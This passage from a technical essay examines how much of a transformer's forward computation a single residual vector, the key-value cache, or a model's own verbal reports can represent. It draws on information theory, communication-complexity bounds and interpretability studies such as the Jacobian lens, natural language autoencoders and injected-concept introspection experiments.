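Later layers use this forecast, so it is readable, but it reaches only two tokens ahead. In Hanna and Ameisen's experiments with couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones rarely chose the earlier words in the line to lead up to it.

A model's hidden states seem to carry information about broad properties of the text further in advance. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which the vector at a paragraph break already carried information about the next paragraph's topic. In *LARFT* (2026), a study of how well models follow instructions about length, the hidden state at the first token of a reply predicted the length of the whole reply, mainly from about layer 10 onwards. How far ahead this information reaches also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models*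 (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information a model's states before it answers share with its states while answering. The earlier states contained information about tokens beyond the next one when the task required looking further ahead, but mainly about the next token when grammar alone determined each step. They also contained traces of correct answers that the model did not go on to give. But the method summarises many residual vectors together, so it doesn't show how much information any one of them holds.

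These studies tested for a word, a topic, a length or a coarse summary. A complete forecast would have to include every attention pattern and activation still to come. A vector that makes "accountant" available to later layers may contain no readable information about which heads will use it. Also, when the software draws tokens at random, no vector can forecast the draw, so none can forecast exactly what the model will compute at later positions.

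### Information that the remaining layers can use

The other difficulty is extracting information from a vector that contains it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted, encrypted messages. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, so in standard information theory they contain as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, even though they are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them.

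To measure the difference, Xu and colleagues first choose a family V of allowed decoders. Each decoder f receives a variable X and assigns probabilities to the possible values of another variable, Y. The remaining uncertainty about Y is the smallest average surprise that any decoder in the family achieves:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

The usable information is the amount by which receiving X lowers that uncertainty:

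I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y) is the uncertainty about Y when the decoders do not receive X. The information gain in the cramming experiments has the same form, with the frozen language model as the only decoder.

For example, let X be two random bits, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Without X, a decoder can do no better than give each value of Y a probability of one half, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. A linear decoder does no better with X, so the usable information for linear decoders is 0 bits. A small neural network can compute Y exactly from X, so the usable information for small neural networks is 1 bit. If one layer of a model computes Y and writes it to the residual stream, a linear decoder can read it there, and the usable information for linear decoders rises from 0 bits to 1.

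In standard information theory, processing data cannot increase the information it contains about anything else. Processing can still increase the usable information, as decrypting a message does. Much of a transformer's work has this effect. Its layers add no information about the text beyond what the tokens contain, but they put some of that information into a form that later layers can use.

The two kinds of representation correspond to different choices of V. *Conditional probing* (2021) points out that if V contains every possible function, any two representations that can be converted into each other without loss are equally useful. This is the standard for an identifying representation. For a readable one, V can contain only the functions that the L − k layers after the vector are able to compute. If V contains only those layers with their trained weights, the standard is what the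 trained model can extract. These standards can give very different results. In the couplet experiments, a linear decoder could recover the rhyme in Llama 3.1 70B, but the model's own layers made almost no use of it at the line break.

If a vector identifies the text but does not make the rest of the state readable, the most direct way to recover the state is to decode the text and run the model on it again. For a vector after layer 6 of GPT-2 small, at the last of 1,024 positions, this means running six layers at every position, or 6,144 layer computations. Only six later layer computations in the same pass can use the vector. All six are at its own position, because earlier positions cannot use information from later ones.

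The layers must also run in order. A value from layer j depends on a chain of j layers, so a straightforward rerun with four layers left could reach layer 4 at most, even if decoding the text took no layers. The remaining layers have different weights from the earlier ones, so to repeat the earlier layers' work they would need to contain a working copy of those layers as well as perform their own computation.

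Decoding the text is likely to be difficult. Xu and colleagues note that modern cryptography depends on functions that are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, very hard to reverse. Nobody knows whether a transformer's forward pass is that hard to reverse. But no published method efficiently recovers a long text exactly from the last vector alone, and Badger's trained decoders recovered very little of the text.

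A later layer may not always need to rerun the earlier computation. It might compute in one step what took several earlier layers, and it can use any result they have left in the stream in readable form. But linear decoders can extract at most d independent values exactly from a vector of d numbers, because any further value would be a weighted sum of those. Superposition allows more values if only a few are active at once and small errors are acceptable. GPT-2 small at full context produces 221,000 numbers for each number in the vector, so a complete readable representation would have to leave nearly all of them for later layers to calculate.

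To represent the whole computation at its position, a vector must encode a prediction of what the later layers will compute. Closer to the top of the model, there is less left to predict, but there are also fewer layers left to read the vector.

An ordinary computer program can get around this by running for longer. Zhang and colleagues describe a program that contains its own description and simulates itself for a chosen number of steps, taking as much time as it needs. They argue that a standard transformer cannot do the same within one forward pass because its depth is fixed, and they cite a proof that a single pass at limited precision can solve only problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth does not grow with the input. But their argument concerns self-simulation nested to any depth. The proof does not rule out a single rerun of k layers, because that has a fixed depth. The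 obstacle to a single rerun is the small number of layers left at one position.

A model runs another pass through all L layers for each new token it writes, and Zhang and colleagues accept that this partly avoids the limit on depth. A later pass could in principle reconstruct some of what happened in an earlier one, but it also adds its own attention patterns and activations to the full forward state.

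## Does attention to earlier positions get round the limit of one vector?

A model does not have to keep everything in one vector, because the attention heads in each layer can read the keys and values that the same layer stored for all earlier positions. This key-value cache is far larger than a residual vector, so comparing the full forward state with a single vector may seem like the wrong test.

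The objection makes little difference to an identifying representation, because the text already identifies the state and the software keeps the text with or without a cache. The objection does matter for a readable representation, because the cache holds earlier results in a form that later layers can use without recomputing them.

### The size of the cache

Heads in many models share keys and values. If each layer has H_kv sets of them, with h numbers in each key and each value, a model with L layers stores

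2 · L · H_kv · h numbers per token.

For each token, Llama 3.1 8B caches 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each in every one of its 32 layers, or 65,536 numbers in total. Its residual vector has 4,096 numbers, so each token adds the equivalent of 16 residual vectors to the cache. The same calculation gives between 8 and 20 vectors for the other Llama models listed in *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), which have from 1 to 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per number, the 8B model's cache takes up 131,072 bytes per token, or 17.2 GB at the full context of 131,072 tokens, according to *KV-LTM* (2026). One residual vector takes up 8 kilobytes.

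| Llama 3.1 8B, in residual vectors | 1,000 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One residual vector | 1 | 1 |
| Key-value cache | 16,000 | 2.1 million |
| Full forward state without attention patterns | 256,000 | 34 million |
| Full forward state | 381,000 | 2.2 billion |

At full context the cache is two million times the size of one vector, but only about a thousandth of the size of the full forward state. If the attention patterns are excluded from that state, the cache is a sixteenth of its size. The discarded queries, attention patterns and MLP activations can affect later positions only through what they added to the residual stream.

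Developers are also working to shrink the key-value cache, which takes 66.1 GB for 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 405B, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026). DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed list of numbers in each layer and rebuilds the keys and values from it. This takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The smaller DeepSeek-V2-Lite uses the same method and stores as many numbers per token as 7.6 residual stream vectors, although the keys and values its heads work with would fill 67.5.

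*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model in which several layers share the same cache entries, stored as 4-bit numbers. The part of its cache that covers the whole context takes 890 bytes per token. Other designs have no growing cache in most layers. In Qwen3.6-27B, only 16 of 64 layers have one, and *Minima-KV* (2026) notes that the other 48 keep a fixed-size memory. Those 48 layers cannot look up an earlier position separately, so the objection applies less well to such models than to Llama.

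### Many routes into one vector

The writer known as janus developed the objection in a 2025 post, *How information flows through transformers*. vgel, in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, condensed the post into a paragraph for a prompt, and Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used the same paragraph. It describes two "information highways". The residual stream carries information up through the layers at one position, and the keys and values carry it across positions within a layer. Information can take these steps in any order, so the number of routes between two points in the network is

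C(m+n, n),

where m is the number of positions to cross, n is the number of layers to climb, and C(m+n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from m+n.

Information that starts in the keys and values of one layer and ends in an attention block n layers higher passes through n+1 attention blocks. In each block it can move forward by any number of positions, including none. If it moves up one layer and forward two positions, it can move both positions in the first block, both in the second, or one in each, which makes three routes. From the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B to the last, across 100 positions, the formula gives C(131, 31) routes, or about 10³⁰.

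Language models can, in principle, introspect on what they computed at earlier positions, as Janus concluded. The architecture lets later positions use earlier internal states, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a model could sometimes detect a concept they had planted in its cache.

But how much information can arrive depends little on the number of routes. All 10³⁰ routes in the example run through the same 3,200 or so residual vectors (32 layers at 101 positions) and end at a single vector, which has 65,536 nominal bits however many routes lead to it. Janus accepts that neither highway passes on a full record of earlier computation and that the width of the residual stream limits both. The routes therefore show that a model can have access to its past states, but not that it can represent them completely.

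At a single position, a model can read more than one vector's worth of information from the cache, provided it does not have to hold it all at once. Later layers can query the cache again, and their queries can depend on what earlier ones retrieved. Over a whole pass of Llama 3.1 8B, the attention heads at one position can add up to 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each to the residual stream, but they add them all to the same 4,096 running totals.

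Attention also loses information when it copies from earlier positions into the vector. A head returns a weighted average of the values, which in Llama 3.1 8B has 128 numbers whether it covers one position or 100,000. If a head gives substantial weight to several positions, their values are mixed together. In GPT-2, the values that a layer stores for a position have as many numbers as the residual vector, so they could pass on nearly all of its contents. In Llama 3.1 8B, they have 1,024 numbers, a quarter as many as the residual vector. Another layer can pass on a different quarter, though the residual vector will have changed by then.

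### What only the chosen token passes on

Attention can pass a layer's output only to higher layers at later positions. No layer is above the last one, so what its attention and MLP add to the stream can affect later positions only through the choice of token. Later positions can still attend to the last layer's keys and values, because the model computes them from the stream before that layer adds anything.

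In Llama 3.1 8B, the last layer's two updates contain 8,192 numbers, or 131,072 nominal bits. The chosen token conveys at most 17 bits of this. Most positions in a prompt convey none of it, because the user has already supplied the next token and the software discards the model's prediction.

The token is also the only way for a result from a high layer to reach a lower one. If a model first works something out in layer 30 of 32, heads in layers 31 and 32 can retrieve the result at later positions, but only those two layers can use it. For all 32 layers to work on it, the model has to write it out as text. The upper layers' work is therefore much less accessible than the size of the cache suggests.

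DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash blocks direct access to more of that work. It has 40 layers, and the upper 20 calculate their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20 instead of their own residual vectors. Each layer still has a sliding window over recent positions, with keys and values calculated in the usual way. Beyond that window, a head in layer 35 can retrieve what layer 20 produced at an earlier position, but it can't directly retrieve what layers 21 to 34 added there. Those additions can reach it only through a chain of overlapping windows or through the chosen tokens.

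DeepSeek's engineers found that the model's performance depends little on such chains. Rebuilding the window entries exactly would require rerunning the model over many windows' worth of text, because each layer reaches further back through the windows of the layers below it. They reran only the most recent window and report a negligible loss. Most prompt tokens also skip much of the computation in the model's upper half, so those tokens have less state to inspect.

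### How much one layer can fetch

Theorists have used the width limit to prove results about which tasks a model can perform. Their proofs rely on communication complexity, which studies how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem when each has only part of the input. Each person can do any amount of calculation, because only the bits exchanged are counted.

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) applied this to questions such as "what is the profession of John's mother?". The prompt lists the mothers of n people and the professions of n people, and the model has to combine the two lists to answer.

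Their proof splits the prompt among three people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has the question. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but cannot talk to each other. Grace can send the name of John's mother. Faye doesn't know which name that is, so she has to send enough for Xavier to look up anyone's profession. If each person could have any of n professions, there are nⁿ possible lists, and telling them apart takes n·log₂(n) bits. If Faye's message were shorter, two different lists would produce the same message, and Xavier would get some question wrong.

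A single attention layer could stand in for these messages. The output of each head at Xavier's position is a sum over all tokens divided by a second sum that normalises the weights. Faye can calculate her tokens' share of both, which is h numbers for the first sum and one for the second. With H heads and p bits per number, she sends H(h+1)p bits. One layer therefore cannot answer all such questions if

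H(h+1)p < n·log₂(n).

A layer with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads of 128 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, the left side is 66,048 bits, which is one residual vector's 65,536 bits plus 512 for the normalising sums. The layer must fail on some questions once the lists have about 5,300 entries. Peng and colleagues also show that if the lists are random and the layer has half the bits it needs, as it does here at about 10,000 entries, it gets at least one question in six wrong.

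The proof does not hold with a second layer, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, because the first layer can fetch the mother's name and the second can use that name to find her profession. Neither layer needs the whole list. A single layer, however, has to collect its information before it has identified the relevant entry. Looking things up in sequence therefore removes much of the difficulty of using a large store.

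*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the method to decoder-only models with L layers and to longer chains of functions. It turns any such model that solves the task into a protocol with L rounds of messages, where the number of heads, their width and the precision set the length of each message. A lower bound on communication therefore gives a lower bound on the model. Such results are hard to obtain because, as Kozachinskiy explains in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024), a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate a class of circuits whose limits nobody knew how to prove.

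Bounds like that of Peng and colleagues also depend on limited precision. Kozachinskiy points out that with unlimited precision, attention could pack the entire input into its output, and a large enough MLP could compute any answer from that. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) considers a single layer that answers yes or no about n bits according to whether a weighted sum of its heads' outputs passes a threshold. For almost all yes-or-no functions, the number of heads must still grow roughly as 2ⁿ/n², regardless of the width of the vectors or the precision of the numbers.

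### The bounded attention prefix oracle

Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, set aside the details of layers and heads. They asked how much information has to cross from the earlier part of a text to the later part for a model to solve a problem. Their abstract model is called a bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. It splits the input at some point into a prefix and a suffix, and has three components:

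- The prefix oracle receives only the prefix and outputs a bits. It represents what the model computes at earlier positions, before it has any access to later tokens.
- The attention function decides for each prefix token whether to fetch it. It can use the whole suffix and the token's position, but it considers each prefix token separately. It can fetch at most b tokens, and if it selects more, the solution has to work with any b of them.
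- The suffix oracle receives the a bits, the fetched tokens and the suffix, and gives the answer.

An (a, b)-BAPO solves a problem if it always gives the right answer, wherever the split falls. All three components have unlimited computing power. A problem is easy in this framework if fixed values of a and b are enough for inputs of any length, and hard if they have to grow with the length of the input.

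The framework shows that on some problems, attending to earlier positions gets round the need to summarise them. To check whether two strings of n bits are equal, someone who has the second string and receives a single message about the first needs a message of n bits. A BAPO needs only one bit and one token retrieved by attention. If the split falls between the strings, the attention function can look for a token in the first string that differs from its counterpart in the second, which would prove the strings unequal. The bit handles splits within the second string.

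Attention to earlier positions doesn't help with every problem. In reachability, the input lists one-way connections between points, and the question is whether a path leads from one given point to another. Whether a connection in the prefix matters depends on the other connections there, but the attention function is applied to each one separately, so it cannot follow a chain. For m connections, Schnabel and colleagues proved that a BAPO fails on large enough inputs if a grows more slowly than m^(1/3)·log m and b more slowly than m^(1/3). They also proved other trade-offs between a and b. Their proof constructs many prefixes that share the tokens fetched, so that only the a bits could distinguish them. If there are more such prefixes than possible a-bit messages, two prefixes must have the same message, yet some suffix gives them different correct answers. The result still holds if the model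 has several layers of attention.

The researchers tested versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini that answered without first reasoning in text, using 100 examples of each problem at each length. Most models did consistently well on the easy problems, but accuracy on the hard ones was low or fell quickly. At length 200, even the larger models did no better than guessing on the hard problems. The pattern was similar in more realistic tasks. Models were much better at finding the one negative hotel review in a set than at judging whether most of the reviews were positive.

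Schnabel and colleagues conclude that models have a small "effective bandwidth", but the width of the residual stream can't be what limits it. Deciding whether a string of 200 bits contains more ones than zeros requires at most 8 bits to cross any split in the string, because a running count is enough. Even passing on an entire list of 200 connections takes only about 1,600 bits, and Kuratov and colleagues got Llama 3.1 8B to use about 4,900 bits from one vector. The models failed despite having far more capacity than they needed, so the experiments are evidence about what trained models do with their capacity. Schnabel and colleagues say they don't know the cause, and suggest that low bandwidth might even help models generalise.

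Reachability may be hard for another reason. Peng and colleagues argue that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it for all large inputs, assuming a widely believed conjecture about computer memory. That argument doesn't apply to counting ones and zeros, which is easy for a transformer in theory, so the failures at counting are stronger evidence for some kind of bandwidth limit.

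### Writing out the steps

Hard problems become easy in the BAPO framework if the model can write intermediate results and read them back. Schnabel and colleagues proved that a BAPO with a = 2 and b = 3 can then solve any problem a computer can solve.

The proof simulates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time on a long tape. The BAPO writes out the machine's tape and internal state after every step. The next step depends only on the current state and the symbols around the machine's reading position. Two bits and three tokens are enough to carry this information across any split, however long the text is.

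In the experiments, allowing about 250 words of reasoning helped modestly, and mostly on short inputs. OpenAI's o3, which had no such limit, did extremely well on the hard problems, sometimes using more than 10,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did well, though less consistently.

Peng and colleagues proved a limit in the other direction. If a single layer has to apply a function repeatedly, the number of written steps it needs grows at least as fast as the square root of n/(H·h·p). This doesn't constrain current models in practice, because with the constant used in the proof, the bound reaches a single step only when n is 10,000 times H·h·p, or about 650 million entries for a layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

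The Turing machine result also applies to facts about a model's own past. The text and the model's parameters determine every attention weight in an earlier pass, so a computer could calculate any of them. A BAPO built for that purpose could do the same step by step, although it would have to contain a description of the model and could need an impractically large number of steps. The narrowness of one vector therefore doesn't by itself make any single fact about the earlier state impossible to compute.

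### Reading the past piece by piece

Going through all the earlier positions is harder than looking up one fact, because each step adds another position to go through. In GPT-2's layout, the heads of one layer can together retrieve as many numbers as the layer stores in values for one position. Each new token therefore lets the model copy at most one position's values per layer, but it also adds one position to the cache, so the number of positions left to copy never falls.

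Sharing values between attention heads makes it easier for a model to read them all. In Llama 3.1 8B, four heads share each set of values and can each attend to a different position, so one layer can copy the values of four positions at a time. Starting with n positions in the cache, the model could in principle read every stored value, including the new ones, after about n/3 further tokens. Every head would have to put all its weight on a single position each time and do nothing else. The model would also have to use each value before later ones displaced it from the residual stream.

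The rest of the full forward state grows much faster. At position i, Llama 3.1 8B computes 256 + i/4 vectors' worth of numbers, where the i/4 comes from the attention patterns. That is about 500 vectors at the thousandth token and 33,000 at the end of the context. The heads can bring in at most 32 vectors' worth at either point.

A model can't record everything it computes by writing notes. A written token carries at most 17 bits, so the model would need about 3,860 tokens to write out the full contents of one arbitrary residual vector. It would produce 64 more residual vectors while writing each token.

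## How much of its own state can a model report?

Writing out one arbitrary residual vector from Llama 3.1 8B would take about 3,860 tokens, so a model can report only a small part of its state in words. A 20-token sentence carries at most 340 bits, about half a percent of the vector's nominal capacity, and a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Experiments can show which parts of a vector the model reports.

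A model can report a fact about its own state only if later layers can read it, but those layers may use the fact without the model ever stating it.

### From a vector to a one-word answer

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) traced information about a picture up to the moment a model answers a question about it. They showed three vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects. They then asked whether the scene contained a particular object, such as a grey rubber cube, and the model had to reply in one word.

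The researchers then trained linear probes, simple classifiers using weighted sums of their inputs, to recover facts about the scene from the model's internal values at the position of the answer. Some probes received a residual vector, and others only some of the logits, the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first three columns concern the object in the question, and the last gives the average error in counting the other objects.

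| What the probe received | Colour | Shape | Size | Error in count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual vector, best layer | 85% | 100% | 89% | 0.60 |
| About 500 to 600 logits | 85% | 100% | 87% | 0.84 |
| About 30 to 40 logits | 84% | 87% | 73% | 1.51 |
| Logits for "yes" and "no" only | 14% | 37% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Guessing | 12% | 33% | 50% | 2.00 |

A few hundred logits still contained most of what the probes could find in the best residual vector, including facts the question didn't ask about. When the question mentioned only a blue cylinder, for example, a probe could often recover the cylinder's size. The researchers also used ordinary photographs and asked about something other than people. A probe could then tell whether a person was present 94% of the time from a residual vector and 92% of the time from several hundred logits. With only the logits for "yes" and "no", it did no better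 than chance.

This is less surprising because there are far more logits than numbers in the final vector. The complete list of logits therefore normally determines the rescaled vector exactly. The large loss of information comes afterwards, when the software keeps one token and discards the logits. Some commercial services show users the top 20 logits, and probes given only those still identified the colour 48% of the time.

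Fedzechkina and colleagues also describe the logits for "yes" and "no" as a good guide to how much visual noise they had added to an image. The evidence is weak on these scenes, because the probes' error was 0.78, compared with 1 for guessing.

These figures all measure what an outside observer can decode. The model itself reported only "yes" or "no", so finding out what it could have reported requires a different method.

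### Directions that lead to words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which found "spiders" in Gemma 3 4B well before the logit lens did. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic designed it to pick out contents that a model could mention, whether or not it is about to.

The method starts with a small change to the residual vector at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the last layer's vector at that position and at every later one. For very small changes, the effect is proportional to the cause, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

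J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix gives one direction in the residual stream for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the residual stream vector along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later. Averaging over contexts removes effects specific to any one of them and leaves a general tendency to put that content into words.

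There are more tokens than dimensions, so if all the directions were available, some combination of them could reproduce any vector. To make the description meaningful, the researchers allowed only a few directions at a time, each with a positive weight. They call the set of vectors that can be built this way the J-space. For a real residual vector, they kept adding directions until the next one improved the fit no more than a random direction would.

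In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the median number of active directions was about 25 between roughly 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. It was close to zero in the first third of the layers, either because those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or because the lens works badly that far from the output. The active directions never explained more than an extra 10% of the activations' variance compared with the same number of random directions.

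By a rough calculation, choosing 25 tokens from Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 340 bits, and a 16-bit weight for each adds 400. The total of 740 bits is about 1% of the nominal capacity of the model's vector. Anthropic has not published Claude's dimensions, so this figure only illustrates the scale. It is also too high, because the 25 tokens tend to appear together.

### Six unrelated words

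Gurnee and colleagues tested how many items the J-space can hold by giving the model lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted a word from the list as present if the lens ranked it among the top 25 tokens in any of the layers where the J-space is active. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read were present at a time. That number stayed the same as the list went on, and older words dropped out. Even six seems high, because the count combines layers and any single layer held only one or two words.

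Lists of related words gave a different result. After the model had read a few animals, nearly all 80 animals on the list were present in the J-space, including those it had not yet read. The model was evidently representing the category, which the lens showed as many animal names. When the list switched to another category, the old words disappeared from the J-space within a few items, but the model could still attend to the positions where it had read them.

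In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic published replies it had invited from outside researchers. Two of them, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, helped develop global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They compare the 25 directions with human working memory, which most estimates put at three or four items. They think the model's figure is higher partly because some tokens are redundant, and that the contents may amount to a single "state of mind" seen from several sides.

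Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, also in the commentary, argue that the lens could instead underestimate capacity, because it has directions only for single tokens and can miss concepts that no single token names. Both criticisms can be right, since the lens can overcount an idea that activates many tokens and still miss one that has no token.

In an independent test, Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and colleagues repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, and he considers the core claims replicated. The results were less clean than in Claude. Changing the lens directions had a weak effect on what the model reported, and the tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

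### Why 10% of the variance is not 10% of the information

Variance measures how widely values spread, which has little to do with how much information they carry, so the share of variance doesn't show that a model can report at most a tenth of what a vector contains. Suppose one number in a vector is either −100 or 100, and another is any of 256 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, with each number's possible values equally likely. The second number carries eight bits and the first carries one, even though the second has about a thirty-thousandth of the variance of the first.

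In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's reports depended far more on the J-space component of its state than that component's size suggests. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then to name it. They obtained a vector for each possible item by asking the model to talk about the item and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space component, which 16 lens directions could reproduce, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance.

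They then replaced one item with another, such as soccer with rugby, while the model was processing the prompt. They swapped either the part of the vectors inside the J-space or the remainder, scaling both to the same size. The replacement was always an item outside the model's ten most likely answers. It rose into the top five in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space part and in 5% when they swapped the remainder. The remainder's effect disappeared when the researchers held the relevant lens directions at their original values throughout the model, so the remainder had produced its effect through the J-space.

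A related experiment required the expected answer to become the model's top answer, not just reach the top five. It used 90 questions that required an unspoken intermediate step, such as identifying a country before naming something about it. Swapping the part of the intermediate concept inside the J-space changed the model's top answer to the expected one in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest of the concept did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the lens directions fixed.

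Part of the first result follows from the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on future words, so they ought to influence an answer in words. The same directions also carry unspoken steps of reasoning, which was much less predictable. This makes it more likely that the model uses the J-space and that it isn't just a product of the measurement.

The rest of the vector, outside this 5%, still seems useful for processing that does not pass through the J-space. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, the model still predicted most ordinary text much as before and answered multiple-choice questions about as well. But its performance on questions with intermediate steps fell sharply, to near zero with the strongest version of the intervention.

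### Contents that appear on request

To continue a text with lines of even length, a model has to track how many characters are in each line. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eleven such passages, and it broke its own lines in about the right place while the lens showed essentially no numbers. Replacing any J-space counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not change where the lines ended, so the model was using a count that was not in the J-space. The model can sometimes bring information into the J-space when a question calls for it.

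When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens. In one example the model answered 46, and after the same replacement it answered 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the number, the model answered "F", for forty, and the replacement changed this to "S". Here the model had to use the count without writing it down, and numbers appeared in the lens at even more positions than when it stated the count directly.

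Given enough different questions, a model could therefore report many more facts than the 25 active directions in its J-space hold at once. But a new question also produces a new state, because it changes the context and so the vectors the model computes. When Claude was only continuing the text, there was no readable number to report, and the question about line length created one.

### Describing a vector in sentences

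Single tokens describe a vector only crudely. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that produces whole sentences. One copy of a language model, the verbaliser, writes a description of a vector. A second copy, the reconstructor, predicts the vector from that description alone. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *natural language autoencoders*, explains that the description can't be checked directly because nobody knows what a vector really encodes. Descriptions are judged instead by how closely the predicted vector matches the original.

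*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how to train a version based on Qwen3-8B. After a supervised start, the two copies, the verbaliser and the reconstructor, train together on vectors from layer 24. The reconstructor learns to reduce the squared distance between its output and the original vector, while reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that help it do so.

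The usual score is the fraction of variance explained. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) defines it as

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the original vector, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average over the test set. A score of 1 means exact recovery. Always guessing the average gives 0.

Information theory limits how high this score can be for a given length of description. Suppose a vector's d numbers were independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The best possible score from a description of R bits would then be

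1 − 2^(−2R/d).

A 100-token description carries at most about 1,700 bits. If the variance of a 4,096-number vector is spread evenly, a description of that size can capture at most 44% of it. At 3 bits per token, which is more typical of English, the limit is 10%. The variance of real activations is much less evenly spread, so a short text can capture more of it by describing the few broad features that account for most of it.

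This also means that a high score isn't evidence that a representation identifies the text that produced it. Two texts that differ in one early word may produce vectors that differ by less than the reconstruction error, and the same description would then fit both.

The descriptions can still reveal information that ordinary questions do not. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a test in which Qwen3-8B had to identify hidden attributes of a text, such as which of nine languages the writer of an English essay spoke natively. The model received either the essay itself or descriptions of four to eight vectors from random points in it. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. The vectors must have contained information about the writer's background, but the model used less of it when it answered from the essay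 itself.

The verbaliser is a copy of the model with extra training for this task, so it is better thought of as an unusually fluent outside decoder, and its descriptions aren't reports by the original model. Gurnee and colleagues warn that such methods can also produce content that has no basis in the activation.

Some descriptions agree with other evidence. At the line break of a rhyming couplet, the verbaliser described a plan to end with "rabbit", which matched earlier findings about how Claude plans rhymes. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English speakers in other languages, and descriptions indicated that the model was treating one such user as Russian. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that a different method supported the finding in every case study. That makes the findings more credible, but it doesn't show how far to trust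 a description that nothing else confirms. The verbaliser also reads only one layer, so its descriptions don't show what the other layers contain.

### Present but not reported

Researchers can directly measure the gap between what a vector contains and what a model reports by altering the model's state and asking it about the change. Rubin and colleagues did this while OLMo 3 32B read their nine numbered sentences. They added the same vector to the residual stream at every word of one sentence, just after the first layer. This vector was four times as long as a typical residual vector there. They then asked the model which sentence they had altered and took the highest-scoring digit as its answer.

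For comparison, they trained a linear probe to identify the sentence from the residual vector after layer 24, at the final token of the same prompt. With nine possible answers, a correct report needs only 3.2 bits, and guessing is right 11.1% of the time.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

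Early in training, the vector that the model answered from already contained the location in a simple form, but the model's answers were no better than chance. The information hardly changed afterwards, while the model got better at using it. This happened before any of the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

The comparison is not entirely even, since the probe learned from 288 labelled trials and the model had no examples in its prompt. But the researchers chose an injection layer and strength at which the released model answered best. When they injected a vector of the same relative strength at layer 6, its accuracy fell to 37.7%. So even in the released model, there can be a large gap between the information present in its state and what it reports, depending on the layer where the disturbance occurs.

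The probe's success is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The same probe reached 37.2% on the untrained model, compared with 11.3% when trained on shuffled labels. In a related test on random networks, a probe could locate an even stronger disturbance with above-chance accuracy 256 tokens later. Attention passes on some trace of a large disturbance whatever the weights are, and a probe can learn to recognise that trace.

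Rubin and colleagues also cite Ferrara's *Open-weight masked introspection* (2026), which found the same pattern with a different procedure. Linear probes recovered information about an intervention even when the models' statements about it were unreliable.

### Noticing a planted thought

A model can locate a disturbance in its activations more easily than it can identify it. In *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2026), Lindsey added the representation of a concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Models sometimes noticed the injection and could name the concept. These results are the best-known evidence that language models have some access to their own internal states.

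Gurnee and colleagues used a version of this experiment to find out what makes a concept reportable. They wrote the start of the model's reply, which said that it had detected an injected thought, and let the model fill in the word. When they injected nothing, the most likely word was "elephant". The lens had shown "elephant" while the model was reading the question, so even this false report reflected something in its activations.

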